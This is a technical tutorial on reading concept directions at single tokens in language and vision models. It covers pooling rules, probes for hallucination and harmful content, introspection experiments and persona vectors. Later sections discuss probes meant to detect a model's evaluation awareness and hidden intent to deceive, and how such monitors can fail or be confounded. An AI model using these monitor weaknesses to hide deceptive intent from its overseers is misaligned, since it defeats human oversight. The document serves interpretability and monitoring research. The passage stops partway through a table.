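3. Score 999 similar tokens with the aquarium direction, taking one token from each of 999 neutral texts. If 39 reach 0.21, then "glass" is among the top 40 of 1,000 tokens, at the 96th percentile.
4. Find the highest score that each unrelated direction gives anywhere in the original text. Suppose 139 of these maxima reach 0.21.

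| Comparison | Share of scores at or above 0.21 |
|---|---|
| Random directions (13.4 standard deviations) | practically 0% |
| Normal distribution with effective dimension 50 (1.5 standard deviations) | 7% |
| Unrelated concepts at the same token | 6% |
| The aquarium direction on neutral text | 4% |
| Highest score in the text, unrelated concepts | 70% |

Steps 2 and 3 count the score itself among the comparisons, so the percentile can't reach 100 and the limit of 1/(k + 1) applies automatically.

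Some directions produce a wider spread of scores than others, which can distort the comparison between concepts. To correct for this, the researcher can score the neutral tokens with all 200 directions and replace each direction's cosine for "glass" with its percentile among that direction's neutral scores. For the aquarium direction, this percentile is 96. The researcher can then count how many of the other 199 directions also put "glass" at their 96th percentile or higher.

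The relevant row of the table depends on how the researcher chose "glass". If they chose it before seeing any scores, the 6% and 4% apply, and these are suggestive at best. If they chose it because it was the reddest word in the heat map, the 70% applies, meaning that most unrelated concepts have a word in this text that scores at least as high.

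## Do high scores fall on the tokens that express the concept?

A concept score can beat every baseline and still be highest on the wrong word. Checking this requires texts or images in which someone has marked the parts that express the concept. Goldberg and colleagues used eight such datasets. Most marked tokens scored no higher than tokens from unrelated samples, but a few scored far higher, and those few were the best evidence that the concept was present.

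### Scores inside and outside the marked parts

Three of the datasets, COCO (5,000 images), Pascal (4,503) and OpenSurfaces (3,578), contain photographs with outlined objects or materials. In an image, a token is a small patch. The main text datasets are 8,868 school essays with marked counterclaims and rebuttals (PERSUADE), 2,232 reviews of the operating system OS X El Capitan with a topic label on each sentence, and 5,427 Reddit comments with emotion labels (GoEmotions). GPT-4o wrote neutral sentences around the Reddit comments so that only part of each text was emotional. The last two, CLEVR and iSarcasm, are synthetic sets of simple shapes and sarcastic posts, respectively.

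Goldberg and colleagues took hidden states from CLIP for images, Qwen3-Embedding-4B for text and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision-Instruct for both. They estimated directions by averaging the hidden states of a concept's examples, training a linear classifier, clustering unlabelled states, and training classifiers to recognise the clusters. They also tried sparse autoencoder features. Each score is the dot product of a direction and a centred, normalised hidden state, so they treat the score as a cosine similarity when the direction is an average or a cluster centre.

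The threshold was the 98th percentile of the scores in samples without the concept, so if a direction carried no information, 2% of the marked tokens would exceed it. On OpenSurfaces, the share of marked patches above the threshold grew through the early layers and levelled off at about 40%. Even at the best depth, about 60% of the marked patches scored within the normal range for patches from samples without the concept. The shares were generally lower for text.

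Most OpenSurfaces images with a given material nevertheless had at least one patch above the 98th percentile, but this could often happen by chance. If an image had 50 marked patches and their scores were independent noise, the probability that at least one exceeded the threshold would be 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%. With 200 patches it would be 98%. Neighbouring patches have similar scores, which lowers these figures, but a fair test still has to compare the highest score in samples with the concept to the highest score in samples without it.

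### Finding out whether the concept is anywhere in the text

Goldberg and colleagues ran that test too. They predicted that a concept was present if the highest token score in the sample exceeded a threshold, and compared this rule with other ways of pooling the scores. They measured success by the *F1 score*, which combines precision (the share of flagged samples that contain the concept) with recall (the share of samples containing the concept that the method flags):

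F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The table gives the results for Llama with classifier directions. The "summary" column uses a special summarising token for images and the average hidden state for text, each with its own direction. The "asking" column gives the results of asking the model whether the concept was present.

| | Random token | Last token | Mean | Summary | Asking | Maximum |
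|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Pascal | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| PERSUADE | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.64 |
| El Capitan | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| GoEmotions | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.45 |

The maximum scores highest on every dataset, 0.06 to 0.14 above the next best method. It had the highest average in 47 of 48 comparisons across these six datasets, the different models and four types of direction. Its lead over asking the model is partly unfair, because every scoring method had a layer and a threshold tuned to each concept on labelled examples, and asking the model involved no such tuning.

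The last token did no better than a random one, partly because of how the texts were built. In GoEmotions, the emotional comment came at the end of only a quarter of the texts. In the rest, the last token belonged to neutral filler.

### Is the evidence only in the highest scores?

Goldberg and colleagues call the highest-scoring tokens *SuperActivators* and argue that only these tokens provide reliable evidence of a concept. To test this, they still used the maximum token score for detection but varied the threshold, setting it so that a chosen share of all marked tokens in the validation data exceeded it. Detection usually worked best when that share was 5–10% and got worse as the share increased.

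A rule that classifies a text by its highest token score needs a high threshold even if marked tokens have no unusual tail of high scores. Suppose the scores of unrelated tokens follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and those of marked tokens follow the same distribution shifted up by 1.8. Then 40% of marked tokens exceed the 98th percentile of unrelated ones, the same share as on OpenSurfaces. Suppose also that each text has 200 tokens with independent scores, and that 30% of texts contain 20 marked tokens each. The highest of 200 unrelated scores is typically about 2.7, so the threshold must be higher to avoid frequent false alarms. F1 peaks at a threshold of about 3.2, which only 8% of marked tokens exceed.

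A uniform shift therefore reproduces both headline numbers without a separate group of super-tokens. The histograms are better evidence that such a group exists. In early layers, the scores of marked and unrelated tokens overlap almost completely. In later layers, many marked scores stay where they were while others form a long right tail, which a uniform shift wouldn't produce.

The advice about thresholds is useful whichever explanation is right. When Goldberg and colleagues fixed the share at 10% for every concept, the maximum still beat the best alternative on seven of the eight datasets. The exception was PERSUADE, where the maximum scored 0.52 and the summary direction scored 0.55.

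### How attention could produce the tail

The proposed explanation extends their simplified formula for how attention spreads a concept score from one token to another. In that formula, token i receives λ times the average score of the tokens it attends to. The new step is that the attention weights depend on the same scores:

αᵢⱼ = exp(γ sᵢ sⱼ) / (sum over k of exp(γ sᵢ sₖ))

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the concept scores of the two tokens, and γ measures how strongly the concept affects which tokens the attention head attends to. A token with a high score attends mostly to other high-scoring tokens and receives a large addition. A token with a score of zero attends to all tokens equally and receives only λ times the plain average.

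Suppose one token in a 100-token text scores 2, one scores 1 and the other 98 score 0, with γ = 1 and λ = 0.5.

| Score before the layer | Average score attended to | Score after the layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.73 | 2.36 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 1.08 |
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

The gap between the top two tokens grows from 1 to 1.28, while the gap below them grows from 1 to only about 1.07. Goldberg and colleagues prove that every gap grows in this idealised setting, and that the upper gaps grow faster whenever the scores, weighted by attention, are skewed to the right.

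Once scores are large, this process shrinks the relative differences between them, because every high-scoring token attends almost entirely to the highest-scoring one and gets nearly the same addition. For example, if scores of 10 and 8 both gain 5, they become 15 and 13, and the lower score rises from 80% of the higher one to 87%. After enough layers, all the high scores would be nearly equal in relative terms. On this account, the tail is visible because real models have too few layers to reach that point.

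The proof assumes that the head's attention weights are set using the concept direction, that the head writes what it copies back along the same direction, and that the rest of the layer adds only limited noise. With noise, a gap between scores grows reliably only if it is already a substantial part of the whole range of scores. The model also ignores the rescaling step that real language models apply before attention, and it lets every token attend to every other. In a left-to-right language model, two tokens with equal scores can receive different updates because one has more text before it. As Goldberg and colleagues acknowledge, the model also assumes some initial skew. It shows how attention can enlarge that skew but doesn't explain where it came from.

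Heads of the required kind seem to exist. Goldberg and colleagues looked for heads that both read and write along a concept's direction, and compared each one with 5,000 random directions matched to the covariance of the hidden states. They repeated the search for the best head with every random direction, so the comparison accounts for choosing the best of many heads. Every concept had at least one such head in every model tested, with a median of six, mostly in early and middle layers.

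They also switched these heads off, starting with the most strongly aligned, and measured the difference between the top 5% of scores and the scores in the middle of the distribution. For 80 of 83 combinations of concept and model, this difference shrank more than when they switched off heads in random order. This supports the mechanism only weakly, because they had selected the heads for writing along the concept direction and measured the scores immediately after the same layer, so removing the heads was likely to lower the highest scores. Testing whether these heads build up the tail over many layers would require measuring the scores at later layers.

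Sparse autoencoder features are an exception. Taking the maximum still worked about as well as the best alternative, but the share of marked tokens that exceeded the threshold hardly mattered. On GoEmotions, the maximum reached an F1 of 0.389 and the mean 0.386. Goldberg and colleagues suggest that training these networks to use few features at a time suppresses weak responses and shrinks strong ones, which narrows the gap between the highest scores and moderate ones. The text comparison also used a different model, Gemma, at a single depth, because ready-made autoencoders exist only for certain models and layers. The exception may therefore depend on the model or layer as well as the type of direction.

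### When a marked token scores low

Sometimes a marked token scores low because the label is too broad, not because the direction failed. In one GoEmotions example, the gratitude label covers every token in "I didn't know that, thank you for teaching me something today!", including "that" and "something". If only "thank you" and "teaching me" express gratitude, accurate scores would be low on most of the marked tokens.

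Even with an excellent direction, we should also expect low scores at the start of a marked passage, because a left-to-right model hasn't seen the rest of the text, whereas the annotator read the whole comment before labelling it. When the model processes "I didn't know that", it hasn't yet reached "thank you", and the text could just as well turn into an angry complaint. The hidden states at that point therefore can't represent gratitude with any confidence.

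These explanations apply less to images. The outlines in COCO, Pascal and OpenSurfaces follow the visible object or material, so a patch from the middle of a wooden table does show wood. In CLIP and similar image models, each patch's hidden state can also use information from the whole image. The 40% figure comes from images, so most of the low scores behind it are probably real failures to represent or read the concept at that patch. The shares are lower still for text, and some of that shortfall probably comes from the labels.

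Annotators could distinguish between the two explanations by marking individual words instead of passages. If scores were high on nearly all the marked words and low on the rest of the passage, the direction would be working as intended. An easier check is to compare the scores of content words with those of words such as "the" and "of" within the marked passages, though the hidden state at "of" can also carry content from earlier words.

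High scores outside the marked part are ambiguous in the same way. Carry-over from an angry sentence can turn the next sentence red, so a reader may mistake a neutral sentence about the weather for an angry one.

### How closely the scores match the marked parts

Goldberg and colleagues also used F1 to measure how well a map of a text or image matches the marked region, this time counting tokens instead of samples. The table shows their results for Llama. The first two columns are for a method they label "direct alignment", which appears to use the token scores themselves. The third uses LIME, which repeatedly hides parts of the input to estimate how much each part contributes to the whole sample's alignment with the concept.

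| | Scores, average as direction | Scores, classifier as direction | LIME, classifier as direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Pascal | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| OpenSurfaces | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| PERSUADE | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| iSarcasm | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.79 |

An F1 of 0.35 on the essays is poor, because a map that colours every token would score 0.33 if the marked passage took up a fifth of the essay. The figures for iSarcasm may be much higher partly because GPT-4o wrote strictly literal sentences around the sarcastic ones.

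LIME estimates which parts of the input bring the concept into the sample, while the token scores measure how closely each token's hidden state aligns with the concept direction. Attention moves information between tokens, so the two can differ without either being wrong, and neither is better in every case.

For LIME and eight similar methods, Goldberg and colleagues replaced the general concept direction with the average hidden state of the SuperActivators in the sample. All nine methods did at least as well as before on both COCO and PERSUADE, and LIME improved from 0.32 to 0.40 on PERSUADE. They used only samples that contained the concept and at least one SuperActivator, so the gains may not extend to texts with weaker signals. For direct alignment, the same replacement lowered F1 from 0.65 to 0.50 on COCO and from 0.35 to 0.21 on PERSUADE. A researcher colouring tokens by their scores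 should therefore keep the general direction and at most mark the highest-scoring tokens separately, as Goldberg and colleagues do with green boxes in their figures.

### Training on token labels

In every row of that table, the classifier's direction matches the marked parts better than the average does. It is also better for detection. With max pooling, F1 was 0.45 for the classifier and 0.33 for the average on GoEmotions, and 0.70 and 0.53 on El Capitan. A classifier trained on individual tokens learns from tokens that express the concept and tokens that don't, so it can give little weight to coordinates that vary for unrelated reasons, which an average of positive examples can't do.

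This advantage depends on having labels for tokens. Most concept directions come from whole texts, such as honest and dishonest stories, so the method is trained without information about which words matter.

*Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) uses token labels to look for invented names, dates and similar items in a model's answers. Each item is labeled as supported, or as hallucinated if the evidence contradicts it or is insufficient. Every token in the item gets that label, and all tokens outside such items count as negative. A classifier uses the hidden state at one intermediate layer to estimate the probability that each token belongs to a hallucinated item.

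The inherited labels raise the same problem as the marked passages in GoEmotions, because the first token of an invented three-token name may be ordinary. When evaluating the classifier, the paper handles this by giving each item the highest probability of any of its tokens, so probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 produce a score of 0.9. Names suit this approach because they have clear boundaries. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a claim, by contrast, often has to be extracted from the finished sentence, after which its words no longer line up with the tokens.

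That second paper replaces the linear classifier with a small neural network and reports better detection, arguing that linear classifiers pick up only shallow patterns. A nonlinear classifier has no single direction, so we can colour tokens by its output but can't compare it with other directions by angle. Its probabilities are also specific to the task it was trained on. A probability of 0.9 means that a token resembles those in hallucinated names, not that it leans towards "falsehood" in general.

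### Maximum, mean or last token?

In the SuperActivator study, the maximum did better than the last token, but Sadeghi and Becker found the reverse. They scored TruthfulQA answers for truthfulness and Yelp reviews for sentiment in a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. The last token separated the labels better than the maximum for both concepts in all three models. They measured this by AUROC and the SuperActivator study used F1, so the two sets of scores can't be compared directly.

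One explanation is that each study read its directions at the token positions where it had fitted them. Sadeghi and Becker estimated theirs from last tokens only. Taking the maximum then applies the direction to hidden states in the middle of a text, where factors such as grammar or position may shift the score. They also used plain dot products, so if they included the first token, the very large norm of its hidden state could have determined the maximum in many texts. Goldberg and colleagues fitted their token directions on marked tokens throughout the text, which favours the maximum over the last token.

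The SuperActivator table contains some evidence for this explanation. For a fixed direction, the mean of the dot products equals the dot product with the mean hidden state. On the text datasets, the "mean" and "summary" columns therefore score text in almost the same way, and differ mainly in whether the direction was fitted on single tokens or on averages. The directions fitted on averages did better in all three comparisons (0.55 against 0.51, 0.58 against 0.52, and 0.35 against 0.28). Fitting the direction on averages helps when scoring averages, but by less than 0.1, which is too little to explain the whole reversal.

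The concepts also differ in whether they describe part of a text or all of it. One clear token can be enough to show that an essay contains a counterclaim, but Sadeghi and Becker label truthfulness and sentiment for the whole text. In "The capital of Australia is Sydney", everything before the last word could begin a true sentence. A review that praises the starter and condemns the rest of the meal has a high maximum score for positive sentiment, although the review is negative overall. Only the last token's hidden state can draw on the entire text.

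The iSarcasm results fit this account. In that dataset, a whole post is either sarcastic or a sincere rewrite. With Llama's classifier direction, the last token scored almost as well as the maximum, at 0.905 against 0.918. With directions from clustering, the last token scored higher, at 0.82 against 0.75. The maximum came first in only one of eight comparisons on this dataset. Goldberg and colleagues suspect that the synthetic text caused this, and both explanations may be true.

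A clean test would fit one direction on last tokens and another on all tokens, read each of them both ways, and do this for a concept confined to one passage and a concept that describes the whole text. Until someone does that, the safest choice is to fit and read at the same positions, and to choose those positions according to what the label describes. (The direction that reads a concept best may not be the one that steers best, so this advice applies only to reading.)

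EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models and tools, removed the mismatch by training a separate classifier for each kind of pooling, but no kind was best overall. Classifiers trained on the mean hidden state did better than those trained on the last token in one collection of datasets and worse in another. EleutherAI also cites 2025 work by McKenzie and colleagues in which last-token classifiers did worse than any method that combined several tokens.

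The mean works poorly when few tokens express the concept and the noise is correlated within a text. In the example with 200 tokens, 20 of which score 1.8 higher than the rest, the concept raises the mean by only 0.18. If the noise is independent across tokens, the mean has a standard deviation of 0.07, so a rise of 0.18 is easy to detect, and the mean would then beat the maximum. But if the noise in any two tokens from the same text has a correlation of just 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.32, and the rise is hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between texts. The maximum is affected less, because the offset shared by all tokens in a text is about 0.3, which is small next to 1.8. If all 200 tokens expressed the concept, the mean would rise by the full 1.8 and work very well.

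Fitting a direction and reading it at the same token position may not be enough to separate two groups of prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* estimated and read its direction at the last token. In Nemotron3-49B, this separated test prompts from real conversations with an AUROC of about 0.8 in the earliest layers, but stayed near chance after that. The mean over all the prompt's tokens did separate the two groups in the middle layers.

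The mean may reflect some other difference between the two sets of prompts, such as topic or format, so this result doesn't show that it captures an awareness of being tested that is absent from the last token's score. The success in the earliest layers is also suspect, because hidden states there still mostly reflect the token itself. If test prompts and user messages tend to end in different kinds of token, that alone could produce an AUROC of 0.8.

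### Learning which tokens to count

Instead of choosing a pooling rule in advance, a researcher can let the classifier learn one. In *attention-weighted pooling*, the classifier has two vectors. The first, v, scores each token as usual, and the second, q, decides how much each token counts:

score = sum over i of aᵢ (v · hᵢ), with aᵢ = exp(q · hᵢ) / (sum over j of exp(q · hⱼ))

If q is zero, every token counts equally and the result is the mean. If q is a large multiple of v, nearly all the weight goes to the highest-scoring token, so the result is close to the maximum. Suppose three tokens have scores of 0, 0 and 3. The mean is 1 and the maximum is 3. With q equal to v, the last token gets 91% of the weight and the pooled score is 2.73. EleutherAI's version adds a learned bias toward positions near the start or end, which can turn the rule into last-token pooling. It also uses several pairs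 of vectors, called heads, and adds up their results.

This classifier beat the mean on most of EleutherAI's datasets with eight heads, but had mixed results with one. On the collection where the last token had done best, the classifier was not clearly better than the last token, though it could in principle have learned to copy that method. The classifier is more flexible, but it has to be learned from the same number of examples.

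The weights can be informative. On a dataset of short biographies, for example, EleutherAI's classifier put its weight on words related to gender. But the weights are not concept scores, and a token can have a high score and almost no weight. Maps of the two may therefore highlight different words, so a figure should be labeled as showing weights or scores.

This kind of pooling works less well on long texts. If q gives one token a value of 5 and all the others 0, that token gets 60% of the weight in a text of 100 tokens but only 1.5% in a text of 10,000. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), on classifiers for monitoring Google's Gemini models, reports that attention weighting also triggers too often on long inputs. Its first remedy, MultiMax, replaces the weighted average with the score of the single highest-scoring token in each head, so the surrounding text can't dilute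 the score of a short harmful passage.

The threshold for a text's highest score should depend on the text's length. The highest of 100 independent normal scores is about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of 10,000 is about 3.9. A threshold of 3.5 would rarely cause a false alarm on a short message but would nearly always cause one on a long document. Researchers who tune the threshold on short texts should check it on texts as long as those they plan to score.

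The Gemini paper's other remedy is a compromise between the maximum and the mean. It slides a ten-token window along the text, computes an attention-weighted average inside each window, and takes the highest result. Averaging within short windows reduces the noise and keeps the search local. In the running example, a single marked token stands out by 1.8 standard deviations. If the concept fills a whole window, a plain average stands out by 5.7 standard deviations when the noise is independent across tokens, and by 4.1 when the noise has a correlation of 0.1 between tokens. If only one token in the window expresses the concept, a plain average keeps a tenth of its signal, and the attention weights have to make up for the loss.

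## Can the scores reveal a concept that the text does not mention?

The most valuable use of token scores would be to find concepts that a model represents but doesn't write about, such as an intention to deceive behind a polite reply. This use is the hardest to check, because annotators can't mark any word in the reply as expressing the concept. Researchers can instead tell a model to think about something unrelated to the text and see whether the scores for that concept rise. On average they do, but researchers can't tell from the experiments so far what a high score at a single token means.

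### Copying a sentence while thinking about aquariums

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) ran the original version of the copying experiment on nine Anthropic models, from Claude Haiku 3 to Claude Opus 4.1. Both prompts told the model to write a sentence, such as "The old clock on the wall ticked loudly", and nothing else. One also told it to think about aquariums while writing, and the other told it not to. Lindsey supplied the sentence as the model's reply instead of letting the model generate it, so the reply's tokens were identical in both conditions.

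To get a direction for a word, Lindsey gave the model a request such as "Tell me about aquariums", recorded the hidden state at the last token before the reply, and subtracted the average hidden state for 100 other words. Each of the 50 directions therefore depends on a single hidden state for its word. The wording of the request cancels out because it is the same for every word, but anything else specific to that state stays in the direction. The model is also about to talk about aquariums, so the direction may partly represent an upcoming topic. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* lists as a limitation that the directions may have meanings for the model other than the intended one.

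Another of Lindsey's experiments suggests that they are roughly right. Lindsey added the same directions to a model's hidden states while it read an unrelated sentence, and asked the model which word it was thinking about. A second model then picked the closest match to the answer from a list of ten words, so guessing would succeed 10% of the time. Every model scored well above 10% at its best layer and steering strength, and could still copy the sentence when asked.

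In the copying experiment, Lindsey computed cosine scores on the tokens of the reply, both for the word in the prompt and for control words such as umbrellas and telescopes. In all nine models, the average score was higher with instructions to think about the word than with instructions not to. In most of them, the score was above the baseline even with instructions not to. Lindsey plots the gap between the two conditions by layer and gives no single figure for its size. The gap usually appears in the second half of the layers and narrows towards the end, and it tends to be larger in the older, less capable models.

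Comparing two prompts cancels the contribution of the average hidden state, as long as hidden states are about equally long in both conditions. But the prompts also differ in wording, since one contains a negation. Lindsey therefore told the model that it would be "rewarded" or "punished" if it thought about the word, and the gap was very similar. The most informative control changes one word of that prompt, from "If you think about" to "If I think about", so that the reward depends on the user's thoughts. The gap then became much smaller or disappeared, as it did with statements such as "I often think about aquariums" and "There is no such thing as aquariums". Producing the full gap therefore requires giving the model an instruction or incentive to think about the word, not just a positive or negative phrase that contains it.

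### The same experiment in open models

The July 2026 replication covered 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with 0.3 to 235 billion parameters. The researchers used Lindsey's words and sentences.

Every model scored above the 95% range for unrelated concepts at some layers when told to think about the word. When told not to, the models scored close to the baseline, though often slightly above zero. The gap between the two conditions again appeared mostly in the second half of the layers, at a depth that varied between model families. It was somewhat smaller with rewards and punishments than with direct instructions, and much smaller with the control prompts. Stronger wording, such as "Whatever you do, do not think about" the word, didn't widen it.

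Cosine gaps aren't on the same scale in different models, so the researchers took each word's gap at the layer where it was largest and divided it by the gap's standard deviation across 50 sentences. They searched the same 19 relative depths in every model so that deeper models didn't get more chances at a high value. The standardized gaps had no clear trend with model size in the Qwen or Gemma families, but with so few models per family, the researchers could easily have missed a moderate one.

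Dividing by the standard deviation also means that a model with a small gap that hardly varies between sentences can get the same value as a model with a large gap that varies a lot. The value therefore reflects the consistency of the effect as much as its strength. Searching over layers for the largest value raises every value slightly. If a word had no effect, its average over 50 sentences would still vary by about 1/√50, or 0.14 standard deviations, and the largest of 19 such averages would typically be no more than about 0.26.

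Lindsey's finding that older models have larger gaps is therefore still unexplained. Claude models differ in many ways besides size, including how Anthropic trained them to behave as assistants. Results from the Tulu models hint that such training matters. The developers of Tulu released a checkpoint after each training stage, so the gap can be compared between stages. In both sizes of Tulu that the researchers tested, the gap was smaller after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

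### What a single spike can show

Lindsey calls the scores "spiky" because a few tokens often scored far higher than their neighbours. Lindsey plotted 16 randomly chosen examples from Opus 4.1 and saw no obvious pattern to which tokens spiked.

A reader can easily invent a pattern for one example. Another of the sentences was "Rain pattered softly against the windowpane." If "windowpane" is red on a map for aquariums, a reader may think of the glass of a fish tank. If "Rain" is red, the reader may think of the water, and if "softly" is red, of how quiet aquariums are. Because a reader could explain any of these words, the explanation is not evidence that the model associates the word with aquariums.

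Average scores can be strong evidence of a difference between two prompts even when a single token's score is weak evidence of which prompt was used. Suppose, for illustration, that cosine scores average 0.06 when the model is told to think about aquariums and 0.03 when it is told not to, with a standard deviation of 0.1 between tokens in both conditions. With 50 ten-token sentences per condition and independent noise, the gap of 0.03 is 4.7 standard errors from zero. But if the scores are normally distributed, a token exceeds 0.2 about 8% of the time in the first condition and 4.5% of the time in the second. If the two prompts were equally likely beforehand, a score above 0.2 on one preselected token raises the probability of the "think" prompt only from 50% to 64%.

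A spike would be better evidence if high scores were very rare without the instruction. This is possible, since Goldberg and colleagues found a long tail of high scores among marked tokens. A researcher could check by counting the spikes in both conditions and for the control words. Even a spike found only under the "think" prompt would be evidence about the instruction, not about a connection between aquariums and the word at that position.

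Testing for such a connection requires pairing the same sentence with many different words for the model to think about. The replication already does this with 50 words and 50 sentences. For each sentence, a researcher could average the score at each token over all 50 words, using each word's own direction. If "windowpane" scores high whether the model is told to think about aquariums, denim or volcanoes, the spike comes from that position in the sentence. Subtracting these token averages, and each word's own average, leaves the part of the score that is specific to that token and word together. The researcher could then reword the instruction and interpret only the pairs that stand out again.

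### Is the model just looking back at the instruction?

The reply never mentions aquariums, but the prompt does, so the scores may reflect carry-over from the instruction. Lindsey thinks this is probably why the model represents the word at all while writing the reply, since some attention heads probably attend to all earlier tokens to some degree. This carry-over would also explain why scores are above the baseline when the model is told not to think about the word.

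The word appears in both prompts, so its presence alone does not explain the gap. Lindsey suggests that the instruction marks certain tokens as worth attending to, and that this mechanism developed for requests to write about a topic. In the simplified formula for how attention spreads scores, a token gains λ times the share of its attention that goes to the word, times the word's score. If "aquariums" in the prompt has a score of 10, λ is 0.5 and all other tokens score zero, a token gains 5 times the share of its attention that goes to "aquariums".

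| | Share of attention to "aquariums" | Added to the reply token's score |
|---|---|---|
| Told not to think about it | 2% | 0.1 |
| Told to think about it | 6% | 0.3 |
| One position that happens to look back more | 40% | 2 |

A modest change in attention triples the added score, and the score spikes at a position that attends to the instruction more than neighbouring positions do. This might happen at the end of a phrase, whatever the phrase means.

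The replication paper favours this explanation. It argues that the effect is unlikely to depend on metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking, because models with under a billion parameters show it and it has no clear trend with size. This is a good reason not to assume metacognition in the small models. It is weaker evidence about the largest ones, which could use both the simple mechanism and a more elaborate one.

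If attention copies "aquariums" into the hidden state at "windowpane", a high score there is correct, because that hidden state does contain information about aquariums. But the attention account undermines the stronger claim that the scores reveal thoughts a reader of the whole conversation couldn't have guessed, since anyone who read the prompt would know which word to look for.

Two further experiments would help separate these claims. The first is to block attention from the reply to the word in the prompt. If direct copying explains the effect, the scores should fall to the baseline, although other prompt tokens may hold copies of the word and would have to be blocked too. The second is to replace the word with a description that requires some inference, such as "think about the place where you would take a child to see sharks". If the aquarium score still rises, the model has inferred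 the concept. A model's hidden states could also contain concepts that nothing in the prompt suggests, and neither version of the copying experiment tests for those.

### Preparing to write, or keeping quiet?

In recent Claude models, the score falls back to the baseline by the final layer, which determines the next token. In the Claude 3 models, it stays above the baseline. Lindsey calls a representation that fades this way "silent" and compares one that persists to a "motor impulse", as if the model were about to write the word. Among the open models, the fall was clearest in the two largest Qwen3 models tested and absent from the Tulu models. It also varied by word within a model. In Qwen3-14B, the score returned to the baseline for "mirrors" but not for "denim".

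The cosine can fall even if the model still represents the concept, because hidden states get longer with depth. Lindsey suggests a related explanation, that a confident prediction of the next token outweighs everything else in the hidden state. The replication tested this with the logit lens, which turns the hidden state at an intermediate layer into a prediction of the next token. Confidence usually rose before the score fell, but across words within each model, the timing of the rise was at best weakly related to the timing of the fall. Plotting projections next to the cosines would be a more direct check.

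High scores in the final layers didn't make the models write the word, either. The Qwen and Gemma models gave a high probability to the correct sentence under both prompts, except at the last token. There, models told to think about a word often predicted a comma or a similar token, as if the sentence would continue. The researchers excluded that token from their main results on copying accuracy. The predictions at that token are weak evidence that part of the score could reflect preparation to write about the word after finishing the sentence, which would fit with how Lindsey estimated the directions.

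### Predicting what a model will write

If scores can reflect preparation, they might predict a reply before the model writes it. *Persona vectors*, which are concept directions for character traits, are the obvious candidates. Chen et al. (2025) used them to detect and steer traits such as sycophancy. *Persona Vectors in Games* (Sun and Zhang, 2026) applied the method to altruism in Qwen2.5-7B. Sun and Zhang had the model answer 50 moral dilemmas under instructions to be altruistic or not, averaged the layer 20 hidden states over all the tokens of each reply, and took the difference between the two groups' means.

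Sun and Zhang then had the model play six games from economics. In the dictator game, for example, one player receives $100 and decides how much to give to another. Telling the model to be altruistic raised both its replies' projection scores and the altruism ratings that GPT-4.1-mini gave them. But when the model was told to be selfish, the scores and ratings were about the same as when it got no instruction. They suggest that the model may be self-interested by default, or that selfishness may not be the opposite end of the altruism direction. If the second explanation is right, a very negative score wouldn't mean that a reply was especially selfish.

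Sun and Zhang averaged these scores over the reply, including the decision and the reasons for it, so the scores don't predict the reply. The reply's wording could account for much of the score. When Sun and Zhang steered the model towards altruism, the word "kind" appeared 1.1 times per reply, compared with 0.02 times without steering.

A forecast has to use the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the reply begins. That hidden state is the same for every reply sampled from the prompt, so it can predict differences between prompts but not between replies to the same prompt. This limits how strongly the score can correlate with ratings of individual replies. If 60% of the variance in altruism ratings lies between prompts and 40% between replies to the same prompt, the correlation can't exceed √0.6, or about 0.77.

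A high correlation can also come entirely from the instructions. Suppose half the prompts include an instruction to be altruistic, which raises the average projection from 0 to 4 and the average rating from 20 to 80. Within each half, suppose the standard deviation is 1 for the projection and 10 for the rating, and the two are unrelated. The correlation over all the prompts is still 0.85. A researcher who can read the prompts already knows which ones contain the instruction, so the figure to report is the correlation among prompts with the same instruction, which here is zero. A useful comparison is to have another model predict the rating from the prompt's text alone, since the hidden state provides new information only if it improves on that prediction.

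The result also depends on what is being predicted, because a score that predicts a judge's ratings may not predict what the model does. When Sun and Zhang steered the model towards altruism in a game about making amends, the ratings tripled between no steering and the strongest steering, but the amount of money offered rose by only half. As they increased steering along a forgiveness direction, the model's choices in several games became less forgiving, even where the judge rated its replies as more forgiving. In one of these games, the model wrote about rebuilding trust while sending only around $30.

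It can also be unclear whose trait a score measures. Sun and Zhang estimated a separate direction for expecting altruism from others. Steering with it changed the model's predictions about the other player more than steering with the original altruism direction did. The two directions overlap, so a high altruism score during a game might reflect how altruistic the model predicts the other player will be.

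Emotion scores have the same ambiguity. Sofroniew and colleagues derived their directions for Claude from stories in which the emotion normally belongs to a character. A high fear score in a calmly worded reply could represent the user's fear, the fear of someone being discussed, or a state of the assistant character whose words the model is writing. Lindsey lists as an open question how far models tie such states to the assistant in particular. A variant of the copying experiment could investigate this by keeping the reply fixed and changing only who is afraid in the prompt. If the scores on the reply are the same in every version, they measure fear as a topic of the conversation, not as a state of the assistant.

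## Does the score track the concept or something correlated with it?

Suppose every deceptive example a researcher collects is also role-play, with the model speaking as a swindler or a spy, while the honest examples are ordinary answers. More examples of the same kind can't separate deception from role-play. The resulting scores can be repeatable and outperform those from random directions and shuffled labels, but still measure role-play rather than deception.

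### How a correlate gets into the direction

In a toy model, the hidden state has two coordinates. The first is 1 when the model deceives and 0 otherwise, and the second is 3 when it plays a role and 0 otherwise. If every deceptive example involves role play and no honest one does, the deceptive examples average (1, 3) and the honest ones (0, 0). The difference of means, scaled to length one, is then (0.32, 0.95).

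| | Hidden state | Projection score |
|---|---|---|
| Lie told in a role | (1, 3) | 3.16 |
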